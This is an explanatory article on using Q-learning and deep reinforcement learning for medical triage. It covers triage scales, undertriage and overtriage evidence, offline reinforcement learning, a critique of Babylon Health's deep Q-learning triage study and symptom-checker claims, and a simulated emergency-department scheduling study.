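# Deep reinforcement learning for medical triage: learning from clinicians' decisions, and what would make it safe to use

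## Medical triage and Q-learning: the background

Medical triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, or deciding who receives a scarce resource first. French military surgeons first practised it on wounded soldiers, and civilian hospitals in the United States adopted it in the 1950s and 1960s as emergency departments grew crowded, according to *Exploring the concept and structure of obstetric triage*. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its decisions to raise a numerical reward. Q-learning, one of its best-known methods, estimates how much reward each possible decision will eventually bring.

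Researchers have used Q-learning to train triage programs on clinicians' judgements, simulated patients and hospital records. Most earlier triage software followed decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Researchers have not yet established whether a program trained with Q-learning would be safe to put in charge of real patients, or what kind of testing could show that.

### What triage staff do

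*Emergency department triage* (Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier, 2011) describes how a triage officer, usually a nurse, sees each patient for two to four minutes. The nurse hears the main complaint, looks at the patient's general appearance, and sometimes takes vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. The nurse then assigns a priority, and diagnosis comes later. Patients get better or worse while they wait, so staff may have to triage them again.

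Nearly all American departments (94%) use the Emergency Severity Index, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). It has five levels, with 1 the most urgent, and the nurse reaches a level through four questions in a fixed order:

- Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, the level is 1.
- Is the patient at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
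- How many kinds of resource will the patient probably need before staff can decide where the patient goes next? Two or more give level 3, one gives level 4 and none gives level 5. A blood count and a urine test count as one resource, because both are laboratory tests. A blood count and a chest X-ray count as two.
- Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the level.

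Levels 1 and 2 therefore reflect danger to the patient, while levels 3 to 5 mostly reflect expected workload. A program that learns to reproduce these levels learns a mixture of the two.

The Manchester Triage System, common in Europe, instead uses 52 flowcharts, one for each kind of presenting problem, such as "Headache" or "Shortness of breath" (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017, *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*). The nurse picks a chart and reads down a ranked list of signs, and the first one that applies determines the category. Unlike the Emergency Severity Index, which sets no waiting times, the Manchester system gives each colour-coded category a maximum wait for a doctor: none for red, 10 minutes for orange, 60 for yellow, 120 for green and 240 for blue.

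Both scales depend on human judgment. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned the correct Emergency Severity Index level only 59% of the time, and another in which they were about 43% accurate on the high-risk question.

### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means rating a patient less urgent than their condition warrants, and overtriage means rating them more urgent. To count either, researchers need to know the true urgency, which nobody observes directly. Zachariasse and colleagues had a panel of specialists define a substitute based on vital signs, treatment in the emergency department and where the patient went afterwards. For example, patients who went to intensive care or died in the department were put in the top group. The study covered 288,663 patients at three Dutch and Portuguese hospitals. Depending on the hospital, nurses had overtriaged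 26.9% to 44.0% of adults and undertriaged 6.2% to 14.1%. The measure is imperfect because a patient who avoided intensive care thanks to fast treatment could count as overtriaged, even though the nurse was right.

Undertriage can harm patients by delaying their care. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 patients in 21 Californian emergency departments who were later found to have a bleed around the brain, a tear in the wall of the aorta or a major heart attack. Nurses had undertriaged 36.7% of them. Among patients with a bleed around the brain who received blood-pressure medication, doctors ordered it after about 118 minutes for those undertriaged and 85 minutes for those correctly triaged. Undertriaged patients with an aortic tear spent 359 minutes in the department before moving on to definitive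 care, compared with 295 minutes for those correctly triaged. Earlier studies estimated that aortic tears close to the heart kill 0.5% to 2% of patients each hour after symptoms begin.

Heart-attack patients lost almost no time, probably because these departments record the heart's electrical activity quickly whatever level the nurse assigns. The comparison is observational, so the wrong level may not have caused the whole delay. Puzzling symptoms could have both misled the nurse and slowed the doctor.

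Overtriage mostly harms other people, because a patient whom the nurse rates too high goes ahead of somebody sicker. The harm grows with the length of the queue. Trauma surgeons still accept a good deal of overtriage. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that the trauma committee of the American College of Surgeons recommends at most 5% undertriage and suggests that up to 35% overtriage may be acceptable. It adds that no inclusive trauma system currently meets such undertriage targets while keeping overtriage within acceptable bounds.

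The right balance between overtriage and undertriage also depends on capacity. White, Cardenas and Nates (2017) point out in *What every intensivist should know about intensive care unit admission criteria* that overtriage to intensive care does little harm when beds are plentiful but can be catastrophic for later patients when beds are scarce. This matters for reinforcement learning because someone has to set a numerical penalty for each error, and a penalty that suits a quiet day may be badly wrong in an epidemic.

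### Three tasks that share a name

Papers on machine "triage" describe at least three different decisions, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

To rate urgency, the program assigns one patient a level. The levels are ordered, so rating a level 1 patient as level 5 is a far worse mistake than rating them as level 2. Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *From Triage to Discharge* that most studies of language-processing software for triage score every mistake alike. Only five of the 46 emergency-care papers they surveyed dealt with triage, and none of the 46 reported use in a working emergency department.

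A triage rating is supposed to depend only on the patient. According to the Emergency Nurses Association, it is dangerous but not uncommon for colleagues to press the triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is full. Where this has happened, the recorded levels depend partly on how full the department was, and a program trained on them will learn that influence along with the patient's condition.

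**Choosing whom to treat next.** Patients with the same urgency level still have to be put in order. Van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues (2025), in *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization*, examined 696,518 visits to Dutch emergency departments. At the hospital that used the Emergency Severity Index, nurses put 68.7% of patients into the same middle level. Staff must choose which of them to treat next, and the right choice depends on who else is waiting, how long each patient has waited and which doctors are free. Each choice also changes the queue that staff face when they make the next one.

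**Rationing a scarce resource.** Intensive-care beds, ventilators and donor organs can run out. Doctors then have to consider how likely each patient is to benefit as well as how sick they are, so the sickest person does not always come first. Under the American critical-care society's scheme, which White and colleagues summarise, critically ill patients who can benefit from life support have first priority, and dying patients come last. The hardest version is ex-post triage, in which doctors stop one patient's intensive care in favour of a new arrival. *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* distinguishes this from ex-ante triage.

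Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that an allocation policy that looks low-risk for each individual may still produce inequity across a population by repeatedly denying the same people service.

### How Q-learning works

Reinforcement learning uses a few standard terms to describe a decision problem. The *state* is the information the program has at a given moment, such as a patient's symptoms, age and time in the waiting room. An *action* is a decision it can make, such as "treat now" or "wait". The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to an action taken in a state, as a proxy for a good decision or outcome. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every state. In the clinical version described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (Liu, Ngiam and Feng, 2019), the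 clinician is the decision-maker and the patient's biology determines the next state.

The *discount factor*, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away for 81%.

A *Q-value* is the total discounted reward to expect from taking an action in a state and acting as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation ties each Q-value to the ones that follow it:

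$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *r* the immediate reward, and *p* the probability that the patient moves to the next state *s′*. The "max" term is the value of the best action available in *s′*. Given the correct Q-values, the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

In medicine nobody knows the probabilities *p*. Q-learning does without them and learns from single experiences, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the state that came next. After each experience the program moves its old estimate a little way towards a new target:

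$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the move. Suppose the current estimate for letting a certain patient wait is 0.40. The patient waits, nothing happens (a reward of 0), and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 0.80. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, and the new estimate is

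0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.432.

A second identical experience would raise it to about 0.461, and many more would bring it close to 0.72. But 0.80 was also an estimate, and if it is too high, the error passes back into the value of waiting.

When an action ends the episode, there is no next state, so the target is just the reward. Rating urgency usually works this way, because the episode ends once the program assigns a level. Q-learning then only predicts the reward for each level. Its ability to look ahead helps only if the program can do something else first, such as ask another question.

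### Why a neural network replaces the table

The simplest form of Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. *Learning Medical Triage from Clinicians Using Deep Q-Learning* (Buchard, Bouvier and colleagues, 2020), a study from the digital-health company Babylon Health, described patients by 597 symptoms and risk factors, each present, absent or not yet known. That allows 3<sup>597</sup> states, a number with 285 digits. No computer could store such a table, and almost every patient would match an entry the program had never updated.

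A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that estimates a Q-value for each action from the state. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target. Because the network uses the same weights for every patient, training on one patient also changes the estimates for others with similar findings. Liu and colleagues describe two additions that stabilize training. A replay buffer stores past experiences and supplies them in random batches, so that successive training examples are not nearly identical. A target network, a copy of the network that is held fixed for a while, supplies the targets so that they do not shift with every update.

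Deep Q-networks still tend to overestimate the value of actions. If three actions are each worth 0.5 but the network estimates them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the "max" in the update picks 0.6, so the largest overestimate goes into the target. The network also outputs a value for any patient, including kinds of patient who never appeared in its training data.

### Why the program cannot experiment on patients

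In a video game, these errors tend to correct themselves, because the program tries the overrated action, gets a poor reward, and lowers its estimate. Ordinary Q-learning relies on this, and takes some actions at random to gather experience of all of them. In a waiting room, that would mean occasionally sending a patient with chest pain to the back of the queue to see what happens, and a patient with an aortic tear could die as a result.

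Liu and colleagues write that such trial and error on patients is often unethical and costly. Randomisation itself can be acceptable. Clinical trials randomise patients between options that doctors already consider defensible, with safeguards for participants. Zhao notes that mobile-health programs can permit rapid randomisation, for example of reminders or activity suggestions, that would be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

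Researchers therefore turn to written cases, simulators or records. Learning a policy from a fixed set of records, with no new trials during training, is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from methods that reuse old data but keep collecting new data as the policy improves. The records come from a *behaviour policy*, which is how clinicians made their decisions. Training produces a *candidate policy*, which someone must then evaluate, often using old records too (*off-policy evaluation*).

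This arrangement is safe during training, but it prevents the network from testing its estimates. If the network overrates an action that clinicians hardly ever took, it can't try the action and learn from a worse result than it predicted. Levine and colleagues report that many methods that can in principle learn from old data often fail when they have no new data.

### Two meanings of "learning from clinicians"

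A program can learn from clinicians by *imitation*, which means training it to reproduce their decisions. Training does not use the patient's outcome, so no record of it is needed, and a good imitator will seldom do anything that a clinician would find bizarre. Buchard and colleagues describe imitation as the more straightforward route, and hope that it captures both guidelines and the combined experience of many clinicians.

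A model trained on clinicians' decisions will also copy their mistakes. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which Black patients in the American veterans' health system received less urgent triage levels than white patients, and other work that found significant undertriage of older people. Pooling the opinions of several clinicians evens out individual errors but doesn't remove a bias they share. Testing whether the model agrees with clinicians won't expose that bias either, because the decisions used as correct answers contain it too.

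Offline reinforcement learning, as meant here, treats past decisions as evidence about what works. The reward is based on the patient's outcome, such as survival, and the program searches for decisions that would have led to better outcomes than the recorded ones. Suppose that eight of ten clinicians would let a certain kind of patient wait, and that such patients often deteriorate in the waiting room. A program that imitates clinicians would learn to recommend waiting, while one that learns from outcomes could learn to recommend immediate treatment, provided that some clinicians did treat such patients at once and the records include the outcomes.

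That chance of improving on clinicians brings risks that imitation largely avoids. The reward may be a poor measure of health. Zhao gives the example of length of stay, which can reward sending patients home too early. The records can also be misleading, because clinicians see the patients who look worst sooner, and those patients die more often. If the data don't include whatever alarmed the clinician (an unobserved confounder), the program may estimate that faster care is harmful.

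Readers cannot tell from an algorithm's name which kind of learning a study has done. Buchard and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method, a deep Q-network, but its reward for each urgency level depended on how many clinicians had chosen that level, so it learned to imitate them.

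## Written-case experiments: the Babylon Health study

Buchard and colleagues trained their program entirely on written cases, short patient descriptions that doctors composed for the purpose. Other doctors rated the urgency of each case, and the program learned to give the same ratings. Through reinforcement learning, it also learned when to stop collecting information and decide. The paper appeared in March 2020, and its main claim was that the program performed "on a par" with clinicians. The chief investigator and most of the co-investigators were paid employees of Babylon.

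### The cases and the task

The dataset holds 1,374 cases. A typical case lists about six symptoms and one risk factor, out of the program's 597 possible findings. Two clinicians checked that each case was valid. Other clinicians, who did not know which disease the case described, then rated its urgency. Each case received one to eleven ratings, with an average of 3.36 (the abstract gives 3.8).

The clinicians chose among four colours. Red meant a life-threatening situation needing immediate attention, Yellow meant seeing the patient within a couple of hours, Green meant seeing the patient but not urgently, and Blue meant self-care advice, with a visit to a pharmacy if necessary. Green made up 48% of the ratings, Yellow 34%, and Red and Blue 9% each. The clinicians did not have to follow any official triage scale. They worked only from a medical history, so the task was closer to advising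 patients by telephone than to triaging them at the front desk of an emergency department.

Training ran case by case:

1. The software picks a case and reveals one of its findings. The program's input codes present findings as +1, absent ones as −1 and unknown ones as 0.
2. The program (the *agent*, in the language of reinforcement learning) takes one of five actions: one of the four colours, or "ask".
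3. If it asks, the software reveals another finding from the same case, picked at random, and the agent acts again.
4. If it chooses a colour, the case ends.

During training the software forced a decision once a case had no findings left. During testing it allowed up to 23 questions.

The agent's "ask" action requests more information without specifying what, so a nurse, a questionnaire or another program would have to supply the questions. Buchard and colleagues left that step to future work. In *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors’ Reasoning* (2022), Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues trained a diagnostic agent that does choose its questions. Language models have since been used for the same task.

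### A reward for every colour at once

In ordinary Q-learning, the program learns only about the action it took. Here the clinicians' ratings were already on file, so the software could work out the reward for all four colours at every step, whichever one the agent chose. For a given case, the reward for a colour is the share of clinicians who chose it, divided by the share who chose the most popular colour:

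$$r_a = \frac{P(a)}{\max_{a'} P(a')}$$

Suppose three clinicians rated a case Green, Green and Yellow. Green has 2/3 of the ratings and Yellow has 1/3, so Green earns (2/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1, Yellow earns (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 0.5, and Red and Blue earn 0.

These rewards serve directly as the training targets, and they stay the same however little of the case the agent has seen. If the only visible finding is a headache, the network still trains towards the ratings clinicians gave after reading the whole case. Its estimate for "headache, nothing else known" so becomes a kind of average over all the training cases where that situation came up.

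This reward does not distinguish between mistakes that are too cautious and mistakes that are not cautious enough. In the example, Red and Blue both earn 0, although Red would take up a doctor's time unnecessarily and Blue could leave a sick person at home. Buchard and colleagues also tried rewards that balanced safety against accuracy, but found that matching the clinicians' votes worked better, so any caution the agent has comes from the clinicians.

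### Deciding when to stop asking

Nobody had labelled the cases with the right number of questions, so "ask" needed a different kind of target. The network's outputs all lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers treated each one as the probability that the action is correct. Let Q be the highest value among the four colours now, and Q′ the highest value after one more finding. The more successful of their two rules, which they call the OR query, sets the target for asking at

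$$(1-Q) + Q \times Q'$$

This is the probability that the present answer is wrong, the next one would be right, or both, if the two events are independent. The agent takes the action with the highest value, so it asks a question when asking has a higher value than any triage colour.

- With Q = 0.6 and Q′ = 0.8, the target is 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.88. That is above 0.6, so the agent should ask.
- With Q = 0.9 and Q′ = 0.7, the target is 0.1 + 0.63 = 0.73. That is below 0.9, so the agent should stop and give its answer.

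Under the OR rule, if another finding would leave the agent as confident as before (Q′ = Q), the target for asking exceeds Q by (1 − Q)², which is never negative. The agent therefore keeps asking unless it expects its confidence to fall, whereas a doctor would normally stop once more information was unlikely to change the decision. Buchard and colleagues saw this effect when they attached the rule to a well-calibrated classifier, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. Its answers tended to improve with every finding, and it never stopped before the limit of 23 questions.

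Their other rule, the AND query, adds up the chances that the present answer is wrong and that some later one is right:

$$(1-Q) \times \bigl[\,Q' + (1-Q') \times Q'_{ask}\,\bigr]$$

Here Q′<sub>ask</sub> is the value of asking yet again. The expression in square brackets cannot exceed 1, so the target cannot exceed 1 − Q, and asking is worth less than choosing the best colour once that colour is worth more than 0.5. With Q = 0.6, the target is at most 0.4, so the agent stops where the OR rule would have continued. As expected, the agent trained this way asked only 1.4 questions on average.

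Both rules worked better when, during training, the researchers defined Q as the highest value among the colours that clinicians had accepted for that case. An agent that is confidently wrong then gets a low Q and a high target for asking, so it learns to collect more information in situations where it tends to be overconfident.

### Results on 126 unseen cases

The researchers trained on 1,248 cases and tested on the other 126. They called a decision *appropriate* if it fell anywhere from the least urgent to the most urgent clinician's rating, and *safe* if it was at least as urgent as the least urgent rating. If one clinician said Red and another Green, Yellow counted as appropriate even if no clinician had chosen it and its training reward was 0.

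| | Appropriate | Safe | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agent, OR rule | 0.85 | 0.93 | 13.3 |
| Q-learning agent, AND rule | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Pre-trained classifier, OR rule | 0.79 | 0.88 | 23 |
| Pre-trained classifier, AND rule | 0.79 | 0.86 | 10.4 |
| Supervised model | 0.86 | 0.94 | sees whole case |
| Clinicians | 0.84 | 0.93 | see whole case |
| Always Green | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0 |
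| Random actions | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Q-learning agent, OR rule, cross-validated | 0.81 | 0.90 | 13.1 |

The supervised model combines the votes of six standard classifiers trained on complete cases. The pre-trained classifiers learned to triage from many partial copies of each case, and used reinforcement learning only to learn when to stop.

The "always Green" row is the baseline for a program that ignores the patient. It gets 71% of these cases right by this measure, so the best agent's 85% is a gain of 14 points. This measure and the safety score have to be read together, because a program that always answered Red would be 100% safe by definition.

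For the last row, the researchers cross-validated the best agent. They divided the cases into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and rotated until each part had served as the test set. They did this three times. Average appropriateness fell to 0.81 and average safety to 0.90, with individual appropriateness results ranging from 0.68 to 0.92. Buchard and colleagues suggest that the random test sets were on average harder than the one in their main comparison. If so, the main comparison used an easier test set than usual.

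### Did the agent need less evidence?

The average case has about 7.3 findings. The agent sees one at the start, so about six questions would reveal the rest, but it asked 13.3 on average. The question counts therefore don't establish Buchard and colleagues' claim that the agent matched the clinicians while using less evidence.

The most likely explanation is that the agent often kept asking questions after the case had no more findings to reveal. From then on, the network's input stops changing, so it should give the same output each time and keep asking until it reaches the limit of 23 questions. If so, the average of 13.3 combines cases that the agent settled after a few questions with cases that ran to the limit. The latter may be four in ten or more, but the paper gives no breakdown.

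The same problem affects another of its claims. The four agents that learned when to stop asked an average of 4.9 questions per case in training and 15.6 in testing. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents gather more information when patients are unfamiliar. Some of the gap could come from the change in rules, since the software stopped the questions in training once a case had no information left to reveal, but apparently didn't in testing.

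VentureBeat reported at the time that the clinicians had needed all 23 questions. They had asked none, because they read the complete case.

### Testing the claim of parity with clinicians

The researchers calculated the agent's score of 0.85 and the clinicians' score of 0.84 differently, so the two are not directly comparable. They compared the agent with the full range of clinicians' ratings for each case, but compared each clinician with the range of the other clinicians' ratings.

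In the Green, Green, Yellow case, the agent's rating counts as appropriate if it is Green or Yellow. Each clinician's rating, however, is compared only with the other two clinicians' ratings. The two who said Green pass because one colleague also said Green, but the one who said Yellow fails because both colleagues said Green. The clinicians therefore score 67%, while an agent that copied any one of them would score 100%. Under the agent's scoring rule, no clinician could ever be wrong, because each clinician's own rating helps to set the range.

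Another difference puts the agent at a disadvantage. The researchers scored clinicians only on the 1,073 cases with at least three ratings. They drew the agent's test set from the whole collection, including cases with a single rating, where the agent had to match that rating exactly. The two biases have opposite effects on the comparison, and nobody has measured either. A fairer test would compare the agent with the same reduced groups of clinicians, on the same cases.

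Even with identical scoring, 126 cases would be too few to establish parity. If the agent's true rate is 85%, chance in the selection of cases can move the result by about six percentage points either way. The paper's much smaller margin of 2.3 points measures how much the score varied over the last ten evaluations, all on the same test set. The researchers also report results for each agent's best settings but mention no separate cases for choosing them. The 1,248 training cases and 126 test cases make up the whole collection, so the choice of settings may have inflated the test score.

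The cross-validated figures are probably the better estimate, since they come from many test sets and the clinicians' scores also come from most of the collection. On these figures, the agent scores three points lower than the clinicians on both measures.

The study provides little evidence on how the agent handles emergencies, which matters most in triage. Red ratings make up 9% of the total, equivalent to about 11 test cases, and Buchard and colleagues do not report results by colour. Even if the agent had recognised all 11, that result would be statistically compatible with missing nearly a quarter of emergencies in general.

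The published figures give a rough upper limit on undertriage among the more urgent patients. "Always Green" was unsafe in 25% of test cases, so in about 32 cases every clinician wanted the patient seen within hours or at once. The agent made about nine unsafe decisions in all. If all nine were among those 32 cases, it undertriaged 28% of them. The true figure could be much lower, because rating a Green case Blue also counts as unsafe. Even so, a safety score of 93% is compatible with frequent undertriage of the more urgent patients.

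The researchers also defined "safe" leniently. If four clinicians chose Red and a fifth chose Green, Green counted as safe. The calculation didn't include patient outcomes, so it couldn't detect mistakes that the clinicians shared.

Buchard and colleagues nevertheless expect the agent to exceed human performance with more data, because the supervised model reached 95% on its own training cases. They take this as a sign that the task contains little irreducible error. But a flexible model can also reach 95% by memorising its training cases, and the same model scored 86% on cases it had not seen.

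### How much of it is reinforcement learning

Choosing a colour doesn't require looking ahead, and the network learns its four targets much as a supervised model learns from labelled examples. Only the decision to stop or continue is left for reinforcement learning.

The best agent uses the OR rule and looks exactly one finding ahead, because Q′ covers only the four colours and so leaves out the value of asking again later. The AND rule includes the value of later questions, but it performed worse.

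Buchard and colleagues anticipate the objection. They describe the task as lying between supervised and reinforcement learning, and argue that learning to triage and learning when to stop help each other. The agent's stopping point determines which partial cases it trains on, which changes its triage decisions, and those change when it should stop. A purely supervised model would need somebody to set an arbitrary stopping point. They cite the agent's 0.85 against the pre-trained classifiers' 0.79 as evidence. They also concede that an agent that picks its own training situations may leave important ones unexplored.

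The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The pre-trained classifiers were a different kind of model from the agent, they trained on an artificially expanded set of cases, and the researchers had recalibrated their probabilities. Any of these differences could account for six points. The researchers did not report a cleaner comparison, which would train the same neural network in the ordinary way on randomly revealed findings and let it answer once its confidence passed a threshold chosen on the training cases. The study shows that a deep Q-network can learn this task, but does not establish that one is necessary.

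### Babylon's earlier comparison and its critics

Babylon had previously claimed that a different program performed as well as doctors. Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023) recounts that in June 2018 the company's founder, Ali Parsa, announced that its chatbot had scored 81% on questions from the exam for British general practitioners, against an average of 72% for doctors. The Royal College of General Practitioners rejected the comparison the next day, according to ITPro's *Doctors reject AI chatbot that is 'more accurate than a GP'*.

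The supporting paper was *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018). A journal version, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues), followed in November 2020. General practitioners, some of them Babylon employees, played patients from 100 written cases. Seven other general practitioners and the Babylon system each questioned these simulated patients and recommended one of six levels of care, from an ambulance to self-care.

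The system in that experiment was not built like the Q-learning agent. Baker and colleagues describe a network of probabilities, many supplied by medical experts, that linked risk factors, diseases and symptoms. Fixed rules decided the triage when a patient had certain danger signs. Otherwise, for each possible triage decision, the system multiplied the probability of each disease by the harm the patient would suffer, summed the results, and added a penalty if the decision was urgent care. It therefore penalized undertriage and overtriage separately, which the later agent's reward does not do.

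A senior doctor set the range of acceptable answers for each case. Judged against that range, the system's triage was safe in 97.0% of cases and the doctors' in 93.1% on average, and both were appropriate in about 90% of cases.

Within days, Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, published a detailed critique in *Paper Review* (Coiera, 2018). He wrote that the cases covered only diseases the system could recognise, so the test resembled testing a model on material it had already seen. A person had to translate what the "patient" said into terms the system accepted, and may have added clinical judgement. The doctors had each seen between 47 and 78 cases, while the system had seen 100. The study used no statistical tests. One doctor had done far worse than the rest at diagnosis, and Coiera found that the remaining six beat the system on every diagnostic measure.

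That last criticism affects the diagnostic results more than the triage results. Without the weak doctor, the doctors' average for safe triage rises only from 93.1% to 93.7%, still below the system's 97.0%. The lack of statistical testing is the bigger problem for triage. The system made three unsafe decisions in 100 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 8.5%, a range that includes the doctors' 6.9%.

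Coiera and two colleagues then wrote a letter to *The Lancet*, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018). They credited Babylon with publishing a fairly detailed description, but found no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and thought it might do significantly worse. One reason was that doctors had entered the data, whereas members of the public would use the actual product.

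Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, replied that the study was a pilot and had never claimed superiority in natural settings. In a statement printed in Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018), Johri also defended including the weak doctor, who was registered and regularly saw real patients. This is fair, since ordinary practice includes weak doctors too. Johri said a larger study in real settings was under way.

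Some of these objections do not apply to the Q-learning study. It used far more cases, and usually several clinicians' ratings instead of one judge's opinion. It also needed no human translator, because the agent received findings already coded in Babylon's vocabulary. The study therefore did not test whether a program could obtain those findings from a patient. Like the earlier study, it reported no statistical test of the difference from clinicians.

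### Whether Babylon ever used the agent

Neither Babylon nor the journalists who covered the company appear to have reported that the Q-learning agent was put into service. Their accounts of the live chatbot describe other technology. A former head of regulatory affairs told Sifted that in 2016 the chatbot ran on a spreadsheet of clinical pathways written by junior doctors, and that the company began building a probabilistic model in 2017. Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019) reports that in 2019 Johri was promoting the company's models by saying that its staff could inspect their reasoning. A deep Q-network's reasoning can't be inspected in that way. Buchard and colleagues refer to a probabilistic model as the one "in production", and write that their own method would need thorough clinical validation before and after deployment.

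The company saw commercial value in the method. Johri and several of the same researchers are named on a patent application, *System and Method for Medical Triage Through Deep Q-Learning*. But Babylon had little time to develop the method before the division that held its symptom checker and triage tools filed to appoint administrators in August 2023 (Sifted, *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business*, 2023).

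The live chatbot's record is therefore not evidence for or against the agent. In February 2020, the cancer specialist David Watkins publicly accused the chatbot of missing danger signs, a dispute covered in the BMJ's *Row over Babylon's chatbot shows lack of regulation* (2020). His complaints concerned the product patients were using, and nobody has published a test of the Q-learning agent on a patient.

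### What written cases can and cannot test

Written cases let researchers include rare diseases that would take years to encounter in a clinic, and mistakes harm nobody. Several clinicians can rate the same patient, whereas a hospital record usually preserves one nurse's decision, right or wrong. The clinician and the program can also work from the same information, which avoids the hidden confounding that affects studies of records.

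The correct answer, however, depends heavily on who supplies it. Baker and colleagues had three of Babylon's own general practitioners, as well as the senior doctor, set acceptable ranges for the 100 cases. The system's triage was 97% safe by the senior doctor's standard, but 90%, 81% and 90% safe by theirs. The doctors' scores also fell, so the system kept its lead on safety, but by one of the three standards it was nearly ten points behind on appropriateness. Imperial College London's *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers* reports that two panels of doctors disagreed about the right level of care for 26% of another set of cases. When the standard varies this much, a difference of one or two points between a program and a group of clinicians means very little.

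The choice of cases also affects the results. Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked for a competitor, Ada Health, tested several live apps, including Babylon's, on a common set of cases in *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps*. Babylon's app included the right condition among its first three suggestions in 32% of cases, compared with 82% for general practitioners. In Babylon's own study, which used 30 published cases and excluded conditions outside the system's scope, the figure had been 97%. Some of the drop reflects patients and conditions that the app did not cover, but the public would bring those conditions to it too. The app did much better on urgency. Its advice was safe in 95% of the cases where it gave any, compared with 97% for general practitioners.

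The mix of diseases in a set of written cases also differs from the mix in a waiting room. When Baker and colleagues reweighted their results by how common each disease is, the system improved relative to the doctors, and some doctors' scores fell considerably. One doctor had missed a very common disease, and that case now carried enormous weight. Overall accuracy on written cases is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in practice, even if each case is realistic.

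Whoever writes a case has also done part of the triage already. Patients mention things that don't matter and forget things that do, while the writer includes what seems relevant. Even an absent finding can be a clue, because a writer who notes that a patient with a headache has no stiff neck was considering meningitis. The Q-learning agent received only findings selected in this way, and it could not ask an irrelevant question, because the software always revealed another item from the list.

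Finally, a patient in a written case does not get worse while the agent asks questions, and no other patients are waiting for the same doctor. These simplifications can be acceptable for rating a single patient's urgency, but not for deciding whom to treat next or who gets the last intensive-care bed.

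## Simulation experiments: queues, ventilators and question-asking agents

A simulator is a program that generates patients, applies the learner's decisions to them and works out what happens next. It can model a waiting room, which a written case leaves out. The learner is free to experiment because bad decisions in a simulator hurt nobody. But someone has to specify beforehand how patients respond to waiting or to going without treatment, and the results depend on those assumptions.

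### Choosing the next patient

*Improving Emergency Department Efficiency by Patient Scheduling Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Lee, 2020) simulates an emergency department modelled on a hospital in Seoul. The treatment sequences come from an earlier analysis of 11,357 visits. The simulated staff are three doctors, five nurses, an X-ray technician and a CT technician. Lee and Lee had no staffing data, so they assumed these numbers after interviewing an intern.

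Whenever a staff member is free and a patient is waiting, the program chooses who to treat next. A deep Q-network receives the make-up of the queue, along with one patient's urgency level, waiting time, next treatment and the average length of that treatment. It outputs a Q-value for choosing that patient. The program repeats this for everyone in the queue and picks the patient with the highest value.

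The reward is the negative of the chosen patient's waiting time, weighted by urgency. The weight is 30 for level 1 patients, 15 for level 2, and 1 for levels 3, 4 and 5. The reward therefore does not favor treating a level 3 patient before a level 5 patient who has waited equally long.

Lee and Lee compared the network with six fixed rules at four arrival rates, simulating 50 fortnights at each rate. One of the four, seven patients an hour, was normal for the hospital. The table gives the percentage of level 1 and 2 patients who stayed too long, meaning more than 60 minutes (level 1) or 180 minutes (level 2) beyond their average total treatment time. It leaves out two of the weaker rules.

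| Arrivals per hour | First come, first served | Shortest remaining treatment | Urgency-and-waiting formula | Most urgent first | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38.6 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 95.5 | 40.4 | 4.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 99.9 | 38.0 | 32.5 | 21.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 31.4 | 61.8 | 13.9 | 1.6 |

At the normal rate, a formula does as well as the network. It multiplies each patient's waiting time by a fixed number that depends on their level (780 for level 1, 330 for level 2 and 10 for level 5). The network does better only when the department is busier than usual.

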